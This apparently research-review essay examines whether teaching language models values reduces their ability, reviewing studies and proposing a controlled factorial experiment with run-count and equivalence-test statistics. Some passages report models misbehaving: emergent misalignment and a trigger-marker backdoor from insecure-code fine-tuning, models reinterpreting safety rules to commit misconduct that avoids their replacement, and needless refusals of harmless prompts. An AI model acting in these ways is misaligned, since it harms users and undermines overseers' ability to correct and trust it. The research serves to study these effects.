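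Removing the safety data lowered the average slightly, when it should have raised it if learning to avoid harm reduced ability. The smaller dataset could explain the drop, because the researchers found that their models kept improving on average as they added more data of all kinds. Removing the WildChat conversations lowered the average by 1.5 points. Part of that drop came from a single test of chat answers, and without that test the average falls by 1.2 points for WildChat and 0.6 for safety. Safety examples seem to teach a model something useful, though perhaps less than the same number of ordinary conversations. A developer limited to a fixed number of examples might therefore lose a little ability by choosing more safety examples, even if adding them to an existing mix doesn't reduce ability.

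Chance and selection matter at this scale. The full model was the best of five runs with different seeds, and its published average was about 0.2 points above the mean of the five. If the version without safety data had only one run, this advantage could account for a third of the 0.6-point loss. Three runs of the 70-billion-parameter version differed by as much as 2.6 points.

The model without safety data was also far from helpful-only, since it scored 74.7 on safety. Many of the answers left in its training data came from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which refuse some requests, and the model probably learned from those refusals. The experiment therefore compares a model with some training in avoiding harm to one with more.

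#### Experiments that hold later training or the total fixed

A cleaner experiment would replace the safety data with other data, so that the total amount of training stays the same. *CapTrack* (2026) includes a similar experiment on legal training, which removed the general-purpose data from the mix and kept the overall training budget fixed. The effect on the models' earlier abilities varied with the model, the ability and the training method, and removing the general-purpose data did not always make forgetting worse. A single safety experiment on one model could therefore be misleading, even if the total amount of training is fixed.

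*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), the closest recent successor to the safety-data experiments, changes an earlier stage of training. In the last stretch of pretraining, one branch of a small open model got ordinary web text and another got safety text. Both then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The safety branch ended with slightly lower ability, which the paper attributes to the pretraining text because everything after it was the same. Preference training caused almost no further loss of ability.

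This design rules out differences in later training, but web text probably covers many more subjects than safety text. The safety branch may have lost a little ability because it was trained on less text about other subjects. To test this, the researchers could train a third branch on an equally narrow subject unrelated to values, such as gardening.

The other data included in safety training also affects the comparison. When Sun and colleagues left the general reasoning data out of their safety training, the model's general abilities declined noticeably and it did not become any safer.

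### Swapping one set of values for another

A content swap keeps the prompts, the number of examples and the training fixed, and changes the values that the answers express. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, come closest to this. They fine-tuned the base model Mistral 7B on Alpaca to make a helpful-only variant, which gave harmful answers to 92.1% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. They then wrote four constitutions, each with ten articles:

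- The consequentialist constitution judges acts by their results.
- The deontological one forbids certain acts whatever the results.
- The virtuous one tells the AI to pursue its own rational excellence and to treat instructions as something to evaluate.
- The subordinate one tells the AI to accept the goals that humans set and to find its purpose in serving them. Del Pinal and colleagues based it on Aristotle's account of the natural slave.

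To check that the constitutions expressed their intended philosophies, the researchers removed the labels and had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rate each one against the two rival philosophies. Each constitution scored between 7.5 and 10 out of 10 for its own philosophy and between 0 and 3 for the other.

To produce the training answers, the helpful-only model first answered harmful prompts. Another model, Hermes 3 405B, then criticised each answer in light of one constitution and rewrote it, over three rounds. Del Pinal and colleagues chose Hermes because it had little safety training that might interfere with the constitutions. They then trained a copy of the helpful-only model on 500 helpfulness examples and 500 of the revised safety examples. The prompts, reviser and training settings were the same for all four constitutions.

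Using the same reviser for every constitution removes a large possible confound. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B either on its own answers or on answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the rest of the setup unchanged. The model trained on Sonnet's answers had an average usefulness score of 69.0%, compared with 63.7% for the model trained on its own, but attacks on it succeeded 26.2% of the time, compared with 11.4%. If each constitution had a different reviser, differences this large could have come from the revisers.

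For each constitution, Del Pinal and colleagues trained one model on many kinds of safety examples, one only on examples about harassment, and one only on examples about illegal acts. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers on HarmBench, excluding its copyright questions.

| Constitution | Many kinds of harm | Harassment only | Illegal acts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 4.4 | 22.0 | 9.5 |
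| Deontological | 6.3 | 22.8 | 10.2 |
| Consequentialist | 7.8 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| Subordinate | 15.8 | 35.8 | 19.4 |

The subordinate model gave the most harmful answers in every column, but the ranking of the other models depended on the training examples. Training on one type of harm also affected answers about other types. After training on harassment alone, the models gave harmful answers to between 32% and 44% of requests about chemical and biological harm, compared with 97.6% for the helpful-only model.

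The models also picked up some of the intended philosophy. Asked whether they would say various statements, the consequentialist model sided with utilitarianism 82% of the time and with deontology 13% of the time. The helpful-only model had been nearly neutral, at 61% and 63%. Del Pinal and colleagues summarise such shifts with the formula

V = Δ_own − (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃)/3,

where Δ_own is the change in a model's agreement with its own philosophy, and the other three terms are the changes in its agreement with the others, all relative to the helpful-only model. The broadly trained consequentialist model scores 21 + 28.1 = 49.1. The deontological one scores 20.4, although it agreed with deontological statements exactly as often as before. Its whole score comes from agreeing less with the other philosophies, mainly utilitarianism. After narrow training, however, the deontological models agreed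 with deontology at least 94% of the time, so they had clearly learned it.

#### Why this doesn't measure the cost of having values

Comparing these models shows the effect of replacing one set of values with another, but not the effect of having values at all, because all four constitutions teach a model to avoid harm. In the printed example, a user asks how to ruin a coworker's reputation. All four models refuse, though the consequentialist one cites the damage to the team and the deontological one cites the coworker's dignity. If learning any of the constitutions lowered a model's mathematics score by three points, the four models would have equal scores, and comparing them would suggest that learning values doesn't lower the score.

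The helpful-only model can't serve as the version without values, because it did not get the extra training on 1,000 examples that the other models did. A gap between it and them would combine the effects of the values and the extra training. Del Pinal and colleagues did not train a copy on neutral examples to separate these effects.

They also did not test general ability. Doing so would take little compute, since the full set of models can be trained in a few hours on one high-end processor. The subordinate constitution would be especially interesting to test because, of the four, it is the closest to simple instruction-following. If the subordinate model did better at mathematics than the other three, that would be some evidence that giving a model its own values makes it less able.

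The wording of the answers remains a confound in any such test. The reviser wrote different text for each constitution, and the researchers do not report matching the answers for length or tone. The broadly trained subordinate model became evasive about moral statements in general, agreeing with only 25% to 42% of each kind and almost never openly disagreeing. It may have learned this evasiveness from the cautious style of its examples rather than from the idea of subordination.

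### The same fine-tuning after different documents

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, varied what models learned before fine-tuning and kept the fine-tuning examples identical. They first trained base models on synthetic documents that discuss a model spec, which, like a constitution, describes how a developer wants a model to behave. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of that behaviour.

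In Li and colleagues' simplest experiment, two specs contained the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained the preferences by the value of affordability and the other by pro-American values. The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper things in unrelated areas such as art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics. The researchers repeated the training with four seeds.

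The fine-tuning examples can't explain the difference, because they were identical for both models. The documents did differ in subject as well as in values, since an argument for pro-American values has to discuss America. Even so, the experiment shows that two variants can learn different values from the same fine-tuning. If a safety-tuned model was trained on documents about its developer's principles before fine-tuning, a helpful-only variant that branched off after that stage would have been trained on them too.

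Another experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to a controlled change in values. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added explanations of the values behind them, and the third added detailed subrules of about the same length as the explanations. They used the same amount of training for each spec, then placed the models in simulated company jobs where misconduct could save them from replacement. Models sometimes reinterpreted their safety rules to justify harmful acts. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with only the rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

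The comparison between explanations and subrules is unusually fair because the rules, the length of the spec and the amount of training were the same. It suggests that learning the reasons for its rules can change a model's behavior by several points.

Their largest effect comes from a less controlled comparison. Training on both the documents and the examples reduced misconduct in Qwen2.5-32B from 68% to 5%, while training on examples with written reasoning but no documents reduced it only to 48%. The model trained on the documents also received more training, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the documents' content. All of these figures measure preferences or conduct, so they don't show whether explaining values to a model affects its mathematics.

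### The same code for a different purpose

Some experiments keep the model's outputs identical and change only the request. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it. The models became misaligned on topics unrelated to programming. Training on very similar prompts with secure code did not have this effect, so the flaws in the code mattered.

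Betley and colleagues then kept the insecure code but changed the request so that the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The assistant was now doing what the user had asked instead of secretly harming them. Models trained on this version showed no misalignment in the main tests.

This design separates values from form better than the constitutions do. When two datasets have the same answers, the length, style and quality of those answers can't explain a difference between the models. The remaining confound is the wording of the requests. The educational requests mention a harmless purpose, and the model might learn to write insecure code only when it sees such words. Betley and colleagues showed elsewhere that models can learn this kind of condition. They trained a model to write insecure code only when a prompt contained a certain marker.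 The model then gave misaligned answers about half the time with the marker and less than 0.1% of the time without it.

The main tests measured behavior, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the two purposes affect ability differently. It would also be hard to use this design to teach refusals, because both models train on the same answers and a refusal is a different answer. But researchers could apply it to other values. For example, they could train two models on identical summaries that omit the unflattering parts of a document, and tell one model that the user wanted those parts left out. Only the model that wasn't told this would be learning to mislead.

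### Would neutral character training do the same?

If a model behaves differently after value training, the training procedure might be the cause rather than the values. A group of researchers and their critics discussed this problem in early 2026, after an experiment on character training. The researchers used versions of Qwen2.5-7B that had been trained by the same procedure to have eleven different personas. For each persona, the makers had written a constitution of character traits, trained the model to prefer answers that showed those traits in many situations, and then trained it on its own reflections about the traits.

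The researchers wanted to know whether these personas would make the model harder to corrupt. They fine-tuned each version on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, then asked it general questions. An AI judge scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted answers scoring 30 or less as critically misaligned. The model gave critically misaligned answers 7.0% of the time without a persona and between 4.4% and 6.0% of the time with one.

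Among these eleven, a humorous persona had the lowest rate. A sycophantic persona, trained to praise users and adopt their opinions, also made the model more resistant, although the researchers had expected it to be the most vulnerable. Even a persona that took a "quiet pleasure in causing harm" reduced critical misalignment to 6.0%, so the protection doesn't require good values. The researchers believe that practising each trait in many different contexts teaches a model to judge what kind of situation it is in.

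A commenter offered a simpler explanation, that any additional fine-tuning might make a model harder to change afterwards. To test this, the researchers would have to train a model on varied neutral data, with the same number of steps and LoRA settings, before trying to corrupt it. The researchers replied that they were working on such controls, including ordinary fine-tuning without a constitution and a run of the whole procedure using a neutral constitution, with traits like "I respond to questions when asked".

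If the ordinary fine-tuning control protected the model as well as the personas did, the amount of training would be enough to explain the result. If only the neutral-constitution control did, the procedure would explain it. If neither did, something about having a distinct character would matter, though apparently not whether that character was good.

Chance could explain some of the existing results. With 1,200 answers for each version, the difference between 7.0% and 6.0% is only about one standard error. All eleven personas did better, but the researchers compared them all with the same baseline, so an unluckily high rate there would make every persona look good. However, the personas also raised the average alignment score by about five points, which makes some real effect more likely.

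The content of a persona did matter in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, where the sycophantic persona raised the average alignment score after corruption from 85.0 to 91.2 and a sarcastic one lowered it to 65.9. The harmless examples used as a control for helpful-only training also didn't cause the damage that compliance examples did, so the procedure alone doesn't explain every result of this kind.

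A neutral dataset has effects of its own, so researchers need to choose it carefully. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* includes versions of OLMo 3 trained by reinforcement learning for different purposes. On one safety test, the version trained to follow instructions gave unsafe answers 10.3% of the time, the one trained on mathematics 35.1%, and the one trained on general tasks 55.7%. These versions differed in their objectives as well as their data, but if neutral training on mathematics can change a model's behavior this much, researchers should try more than one kind of neutral data.

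Character can also lower a test score without reducing ability. In the work that introduced the personas, the one that enjoyed causing harm lowered Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, from 54.7% to 35.6%. A persona trained to mislead people might give wrong answers even when the model could answer correctly.

### Two comparisons in one OpenAI paper

OpenAI compared two ways of teaching a model to avoid harm, once with a controlled pair of models and once with a pair it had released. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), researchers describe a change from training models to refuse harmful requests to training them to be as helpful as they safely can. During reinforcement learning, the new method scores each answer for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

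r = h · s.

A detailed answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.2 earns 0.18. A flat refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1. An answer that declines the dangerous part and offers a useful alternative, with h = 0.6 and s = 1, earns 0.6. The model therefore has an incentive to do better than a stock refusal, and Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming data lacked that incentive.

The released models were o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking, which it had trained with the new method. These two models also differed in architecture, training data and overall capability. For the controlled pair, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup like o4-mini's. They kept the architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and rest of the post-training the same, and changed only the method of safety training.

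Human reviewers compared each pair on up to 2,000 prompts related to illicit behaviour, without knowing which model wrote which answer. The table shows the share of answers they rated safe and how often they found each model's answer more helpful. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Pair | Safe, refusal training | Safe, new method | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
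| Controlled models | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The lead in helpfulness was 23 points in the controlled pair and 24 in the released pair. The uncontrolled comparison of the released pair was therefore close to correct in this case, but confirming that required the controlled comparison.

The two comparisons gave different results on another measure, in which automatic graders scored the models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. On openly malicious prompts, GPT-5 Thinking was 10 points safer than o3, while the controlled models were about equally safe. Most of the 10-point improvement must therefore have come from GPT-5's other advantages or from the method working better in a stronger model, which Yuan and colleagues think likely. Someone who saw only the released models would probably have credited the new method with the whole improvement.

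Both controlled models learned to avoid harm, so the experiment doesn't measure what a model loses by learning to do so. It shows that two models with the same amount of safety training can differ greatly in how helpful people find them. When a helpful-only variant beats a refusal-trained model in such comparisons, some of its lead may come from how the other model learned to refuse. The reported scores come from safety-related prompts, so they can't show whether either method affects performance in mathematics or programming.

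The two models in the controlled pair may also have been trained on different rules. OpenAI had rewritten its policy on illicit behaviour around the same time. The old policy required models to refuse anything that resembled a request for instructions on wrongdoing, while the new one allows general information, such as a broad overview of how car thieves work. Yuan and colleagues describe the training method as the only intended difference, but they don't specify which policy the refusal-trained model learned. If it learned the old one, some of the 23-point lead in helpfulness came from the new policy's more permissive rules.

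## What experiment would settle the size of the cost?

The missing experiment would train many copies of one model on examples that differ only in the values they express, then test every copy on ordinary mathematics and programming. It would use both short and long examples, because form can matter more than content. Training 11 copies on each combination of three kinds of content and two forms would take 66 runs, which is a lot for a large model but should be manageable for a small one with small training sets. Del Pinal and colleagues, for example, trained 12 constitution-based versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples each.

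### The arms

All the copies start from one checkpoint, a saved model that can already reason and follow instructions but has had little training in avoiding harm. The researchers divide the copies into groups, called arms, and train each arm on different examples.

| Arm | What the extra examples teach |
|---|---|
| Values | Declining or redirecting some requests because they would hurt someone |
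| Compliance | Carrying out those same requests because the user asked |
| Conventions | Following arbitrary rules that are as complex as the values |
| Untouched | Nothing, because the checkpoint gets no extra training |

The dispute is about the performance gap between the values and compliance arms. The conventions arm is the matched control, so comparing it with each of those arms shows separately how much performance the model loses by learning values and by learning to comply. Comparing the conventions arm with the untouched checkpoint shows how much the model loses from extra training on a narrow set of examples, whatever they teach.

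An experiment on harmful advice illustrates why the untouched checkpoint is a poor baseline by itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3.5-9B on the same 6,000 medical questions, with either correct or subtly harmful answers. The untouched model refused 87% of harmful requests, the copy trained on correct answers 79%, and the copy trained on harmful answers 62%. The harmful answers seem to have lowered the refusal rate by 25 points when the baseline is the untouched model, but by only 16 when it is the copy trained on correct answers. The nine-point difference between these estimates may be chance, as the test had only 35 questions. Kaplan tested conduct rather than ability, but the same design would work for testing mathematical ability.

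The values and compliance arms can use identical prompts, which needn't be dangerous. A user might ask for a misleading advertisement, a padded expense claim or a cruel joke about a colleague. The conventions arm can't use these prompts, because writing the advertisement teaches compliance and declining teaches values. It needs requests of similar length and difficulty that trigger an arbitrary rule, such as never giving train times and sending users to the station instead. Such a rule also teaches a model to decline, but without a moral reason.

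All three arms should share the rest of their training examples, including ordinary mathematics and programming. Each arm also needs requests that resemble its trigger but fall outside the rule, or the model may learn to decline far too often. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the full R1-ACT dataset, which contains some harmless requests, it avoided needless refusals on 81% of the XSTest prompts. After training on ten R1-ACT examples, all harmful, it did so on only 44%. The smaller number of examples probably didn't cause the drop, since cutting DirectRefusal from 1,000 examples to ten barely changed the XSTest result.

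### Holding the rest equal

The checkpoint should write the answers for every arm, because otherwise the author's style becomes a confound. The researchers can put an arm's rules in the prompt, collect the answers, and remove the rules before training. Style may have confounded Kaplan's second experiment, on financial advice. Only the risky answers were public, so Kaplan had another model write prudent ones of similar length and tone, and the two sets probably had different authors. Even with a single author, the rules in the prompt may make one arm's text less natural than another's, so the researchers should measure how unfamiliar each set is to the checkpoint and rewrite the answers if the sets differ much.

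Within each form, the arms should have the same number of examples and nearly the same number of tokens. Arms with different forms can't match on both. If short answers average 20 tokens and long ones 400, matching the tokens in 1,000 long answers takes 20,000 short ones. It is simpler to match the number of examples and treat length as part of the form, since the difference in length doesn't affect comparisons between kinds of content.

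The new examples should also enter training at the same point in every arm. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models that learned both to refuse harmful requests and to admit when they didn't know an answer. Teaching safety first substantially reduced the models' general ability, while teaching it second preserved that ability.

The researchers should try the same number of settings for each arm. They then fix the best setting for each arm and train new copies with new seeds, so that a lucky tuning run can't enter the results.

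Before comparing ability, the researchers must check that each arm learned what it was meant to. Xie and colleagues also trained s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal examples with a memory-saving version of LoRA. Its average reasoning score (58.0%) and its safety score (38.3%) both stayed about where they had started. The model hadn't learned to refuse, so its unchanged reasoning score isn't evidence that a model can learn to refuse without losing reasoning ability.

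The scoring rules also need to be final before anyone sees a result, including how the program extracts answers, how long answers may be and how it treats refusals. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) changed only the filter that extracts answers from one model's output, which raised its GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%. The arms should also run on the same machines, because Kaplan's scores for one unchanged model varied by up to about three points between servers.

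The experiment should test a reasoning model with reasoning on and off. In Kaplan's experiment, when a copy trained on 75% harmful answers reasoned first, it gave aligned answers to questions about its self-interest almost as often as the control. With reasoning off, it did so 30 percentage points less often. A loss of ability might also appear in only one mode.

### A worked example

Suppose the untouched checkpoint scores 60 on a mathematics test, and the researchers train four kinds of copy from it. The scores are invented.

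| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral content | 36 | 57 |
| Value content | 33 | 56 |

Compared with the untouched checkpoint, a model trained on the short value version loses 27 points and a model trained on short neutral answers loses 24, so the value content accounts for only three points. Without the neutral model, an experimenter would attribute the full 27-point loss to the value content. With long answers, the total loss is four points, and the value content accounts for one.

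A design like this, with a model for every combination of content and form, is called a full factorial. The main effect of content is its average effect over the two forms, (3 + 1)/2 = 2 points. The main effect of form is (21 + 23)/2 = 22 points. The interaction is 3 − 1 = 2 points, which is how much more the values cost when the answers are short. If L is 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones, and V is 1 for value content and 0 for neutral content, the four scores are

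score = 36 + 21L − 3V + 2LV.

Because of the interaction, the two-point average doesn't match the cost in either form. A developer who plans to use long answers needs the one-point figure.

The full design adds the compliance arm. Suppose it scores 34 with short answers and 55 with long ones, so that learning to comply lowers the score by two points at either length. The helpful-only variant then beats the safety-tuned one by a point when both learn from short answers and loses by a point when both learn from long ones, so two careful laboratories that each tested a different length would publish opposite conclusions.

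### How many runs

Published error bars usually cover only the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard method, which treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool. The standard error of a score is then √(Var(s)/n), where s is the score on a question and n is the number of questions. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question, which removes the variation that comes from some questions being hard for both. These calculations apply only to the two trained models being tested. Training either one again with a new seed would give a different model with a different score, and adding test questions doesn't measure how much the score would change.

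Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to a model's answers varying when it repeats the same question. On a test of 164 programming problems, comparing typical models question by question and averaging over repeated answers cuts the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Wang also mentions noise from training seeds, which sampling more answers from the same two models can't reduce.

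If σ is the standard deviation between training runs and each arm has R runs, the squared standard error of the difference between two arms is

SE² = 2σ²/R + q²,

where q is the error from questions and answers. Ignoring q, the number of runs per arm needed to detect a difference of Δ is

R = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/Δ]².

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For σ = 0.8 and Δ = 1, R is just over 10, so each arm needs about 11 runs. With 11 runs per cell, the two-by-two design has 44 runs. The main effect of content is estimated from all the runs, so six per cell would be enough to detect an average cost of one point. Detecting a one-point interaction takes 21 runs per cell.

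The value of 0.8 is an assumption, and real values vary widely. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports 0.3 points over three training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They repeated one configuration with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4. Before this check, they had spent weeks interpreting differences smaller than that. With σ = 4.4, detecting a one-point difference would take over 300 runs per arm. The run that scored 68.7 also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting may explain part of its low score.

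The spread also depends on the test. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models with five seeds and found standard deviations from about 0.3 points on one language task to 4.3 on another (variances of 0.07 and 18.22). Small mathematics tests are a poor choice because their scores can vary widely even without retraining. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models with 20 sampling seeds each and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. On AIME24, which several of the safety tax studies used, one extra correct answer adds more than three points.

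Researchers should therefore measure σ in a pilot, but a small pilot will give only a rough estimate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did three runs, which showed only that σ was probably between 2.3 and 27.7. With 11 runs, a measured value of 0.8 would mean a true value between about 0.6 and 1.4.

Comparing the last few checkpoints of a single training run may show which tests are noisy, using less compute than repeating the run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion parameters each, changing either the random starting weights or the order of the data. Tests that varied a lot between these models also varied a lot between the last few checkpoints of a single run. The checkpoint variation explained 82% of the differences between tests in noise from starting weights and 86% of the differences in noise from data order. These were pretraining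 runs, so the method needs checking on short fine-tuning runs before anyone relies on it there.

The choice of questions adds further error, q. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, and in the median comparison one model was right and the other wrong on 12% of the questions. If two arms disagree that often on 5,000 questions, q is about 0.5 points, and the smallest difference that 11 runs per arm can reliably detect rises from one point to about 1.7. With 20,000 questions, it rises to about 1.2. The 1.7 and 1.2 figures are somewhat too high, because averaging over the runs removes part of the disagreement.

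### Showing that the cost is small

Suppose researchers train three copies per arm and find that value content lowers the score by 0.8 points. If σ is 0.8, the standard error is about 0.65 points and the difference isn't statistically significant, so they might report that value content doesn't lower the score. But the result fits a reduction of 1.6 points as well as it fits zero. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about −1.0 to 2.6 points, so the experiment was too small to show whether value content lowers the score.

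An equivalence test can support a claim that the performance loss from safety tuning is negligible. Before seeing any results, the researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would call negligible. If the margin is one point, they run one test to rule out a loss of a point or more and another to rule out a gain of a point or more. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to fit between −1 and +1.

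With 11 runs per arm and no question noise, that interval extends about 0.6 points either side of the measured difference, so a measured cost of 0.3 points would pass and one of 0.8 would fail. If the true cost is zero, 11 runs per arm give about an 80% chance of passing. The same chance requires about 32 runs per arm if the true cost is half a point, or about 44 if the true cost is zero and the margin is half a point.

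Few claims that two models perform equally well meet this standard. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none stated a numerical margin in advance. Choosing the margin afterwards makes the claim weaker. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) explains that a margin taken from the data can only rule out effects larger than itself and may be too wide to be interesting.

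Singh also calculates that an equivalence test on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, needs 2,164 questions for a two-point margin and 8,656 for a one-point margin. These figures are too low for the 80% success rate Singh intends. An equivalence test consists of two tests that must both succeed. With Singh's figures, each has an 80% chance of succeeding when the models are equally good, but both succeed only about 60% of the time. Reaching 80% with a one-point margin takes about 12,000 questions.

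A model can pass an equivalence test on its average score and still have lost ability in some subjects. In 145 of Singh's comparisons the two models had identical scores, and in 128 of those they got different questions right. If value training made a model two points worse at geometry and two points better at algebra, the average might not change. The researchers should choose an equivalence margin for each subject they care about.

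### Can anyone separate content from form?

Kim and Kim (2026) showed in *Refuse without Refusal* that a model can learn to avoid harm without the stock phrases. Their finding is a response to the objection that separating shortness from refusing is artificial because declining takes fewer words than helping. They split the safe answers to 256 harmful prompts into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reasons for refusing. Then they trained base models on the statement, the reasons or both, along with 1,024 ordinary examples.

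After training on only the reasons for refusing, Llama-3.1-8B complied with just 2% and 6% of the requests in two harmful sets. It answered 71% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 39% when a refusal statement came before the reasons. Kim and Kim then replaced the refusal statement with "Thank you for asking!", which has no moral content, and the model answered only 44%. Much of what looks like excess caution can therefore come from a fixed opening.

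The three versions scored about the same on general ability, with averages between 53.3% and 54.1% for Llama. Kim and Kim used a form of LoRA, so training all the weights might have produced larger differences. On MMLU, the version with reasons alone scored four to six points below the other two for Llama, but four to seven points above them for Mistral. Without repeated runs, it's hard to know whether these differences are due to chance.

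Still, matching can't make the text in the two arms the same, because a long answer in the values arm discusses harm to other people and a long answer in the conventions arm discusses train times. The researchers can have the checkpoint write several independent sets of answers for each arm and check whether the cost of values stays similar from set to set. If it doesn't, the cost of values has no single size, and they can report only the cost of particular ways of teaching values. A large interaction in the two-by-two design would lead to the same conclusion.

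#### Neutral rules are norms too

A model trained not to give train times still learns to put a rule ahead of what the user wants. If deferring to rules is what reduces ability, the conventions arm will lose ability too, and comparing it with the values arm will make the values seem to have no effect. Comparing both arms with the untouched checkpoint helps to reveal this, as does adding an arm trained on the same number of ordinary helpful answers with no rules. If the values and conventions arms score the same and both fall well below the ordinary one, rules reduce ability, but moral rules reduce it no more than others.

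Arbitrary rules may also be harder to learn than moral ones, since pretraining text has much more about cruelty than about assistants that won't discuss trains. The model might then have to change more to learn the conventions, which would again hide a cost of values. Researchers should use at least two unrelated sets of conventions and record how quickly the model learns each. Judges who don't know the experiment's purpose should also rate every set for moral content, much as Del Pinal and colleagues had their constitutions rated without labels.

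#### A model nobody would ship

Another limit of the matched experiment is that no company would release a fully matched model. Companies choose the data and training that suit their product, and none would ship the short-answer model that scores 33. The experiment measures the effect of values with all else equal, but the commercial argument depends on the gap between the best version of each variant.

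The same experiment also gives a first estimate of the commercial gap. In the example, the best value-trained model scores 56, while a developer who doesn't care about values can keep the untouched checkpoint at 60. The gap is four points, of which value content accounts for one. The other three come from narrow extra training, and a developer who trains in the values might recover them by mixing in more mathematics. To measure the gap better, researchers would give separate teams the same budget and have each build the best model it could, one with the values and one without. Differences in skill between teams would add noise, so the study would need several teams on each side.

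#### From small models to large ones

Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Larger preference models handled mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data better in Bai and colleagues' study and in one of Tanwar and Atanasova's two model families, so an experiment on small models could well overstate the cost. It could also understate the cost, because a large model may have abilities that a small one lacks and so can't lose.

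Heineman and colleagues tested when small models' results predict those of larger ones. They ranked 25 pretraining datasets using models of 60 to 750 million parameters, then compared the rankings with those from models with a billion. The rankings matched more often on tests where the models' scores were spread widely relative to the noise, and that ratio explained about 63% of the variation in how often they matched. But those datasets often produced large differences in scores, and the largest model was small by current standards. For a loss of one or two points, it would be sensible to run the whole design at three or more model sizes and see whether the content effect shrinks, grows or changes sign. A steady trend would be decent evidence about somewhat larger models but weak evidence about the largest.

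### Cheaper designs

The researchers can pretrain the frontier model once instead of 44 times, because all the arms share that stage. They can then start each arm from the same checkpoint, saved just before the value training, and repeat only the last stage. If that stage uses 0.1% of the whole run's computing power, 44 branches add 4.4%.

A company could also train fewer copies and estimate σ from smaller models. If σ is 0.8, one run per arm can reliably detect a difference of about 3.2 points, and two runs per arm can detect about 2.2, before accounting for question noise. Either design could distinguish a one-point cost from a 27-point cost, but not from zero. Adding even one matched control to each helpful-only comparison would greatly improve on current practice.

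Leaving out the short answers halves the two-by-two design to 22 runs. The researchers could no longer estimate the interaction, but they could still estimate the content effect for long answers, which developers are likelier to use. Kaplan's experiment suggests they could also save runs by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the neutral examples with value examples and looking for a trend. If ability declines steadily with the share of value examples, every run contributes to the estimate. A sudden drop at a high share would suggest that a developer can teach the values with little loss of ability by using fewer value examples.

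Late branching can't detect the effect of values the model learned from its pretraining text, or of documents about its developer's principles that it was trained on before the branch. It also can't show whether a long stretch of reinforcement learning after the value training would repair a loss or deepen it. Because every branch starts from the same checkpoint, the results apply only to that checkpoint, even with a hundred seeds. Repeating the experiment with two or three separately trained models would reveal more about the effect of values in general than adding the same number of runs to one model.
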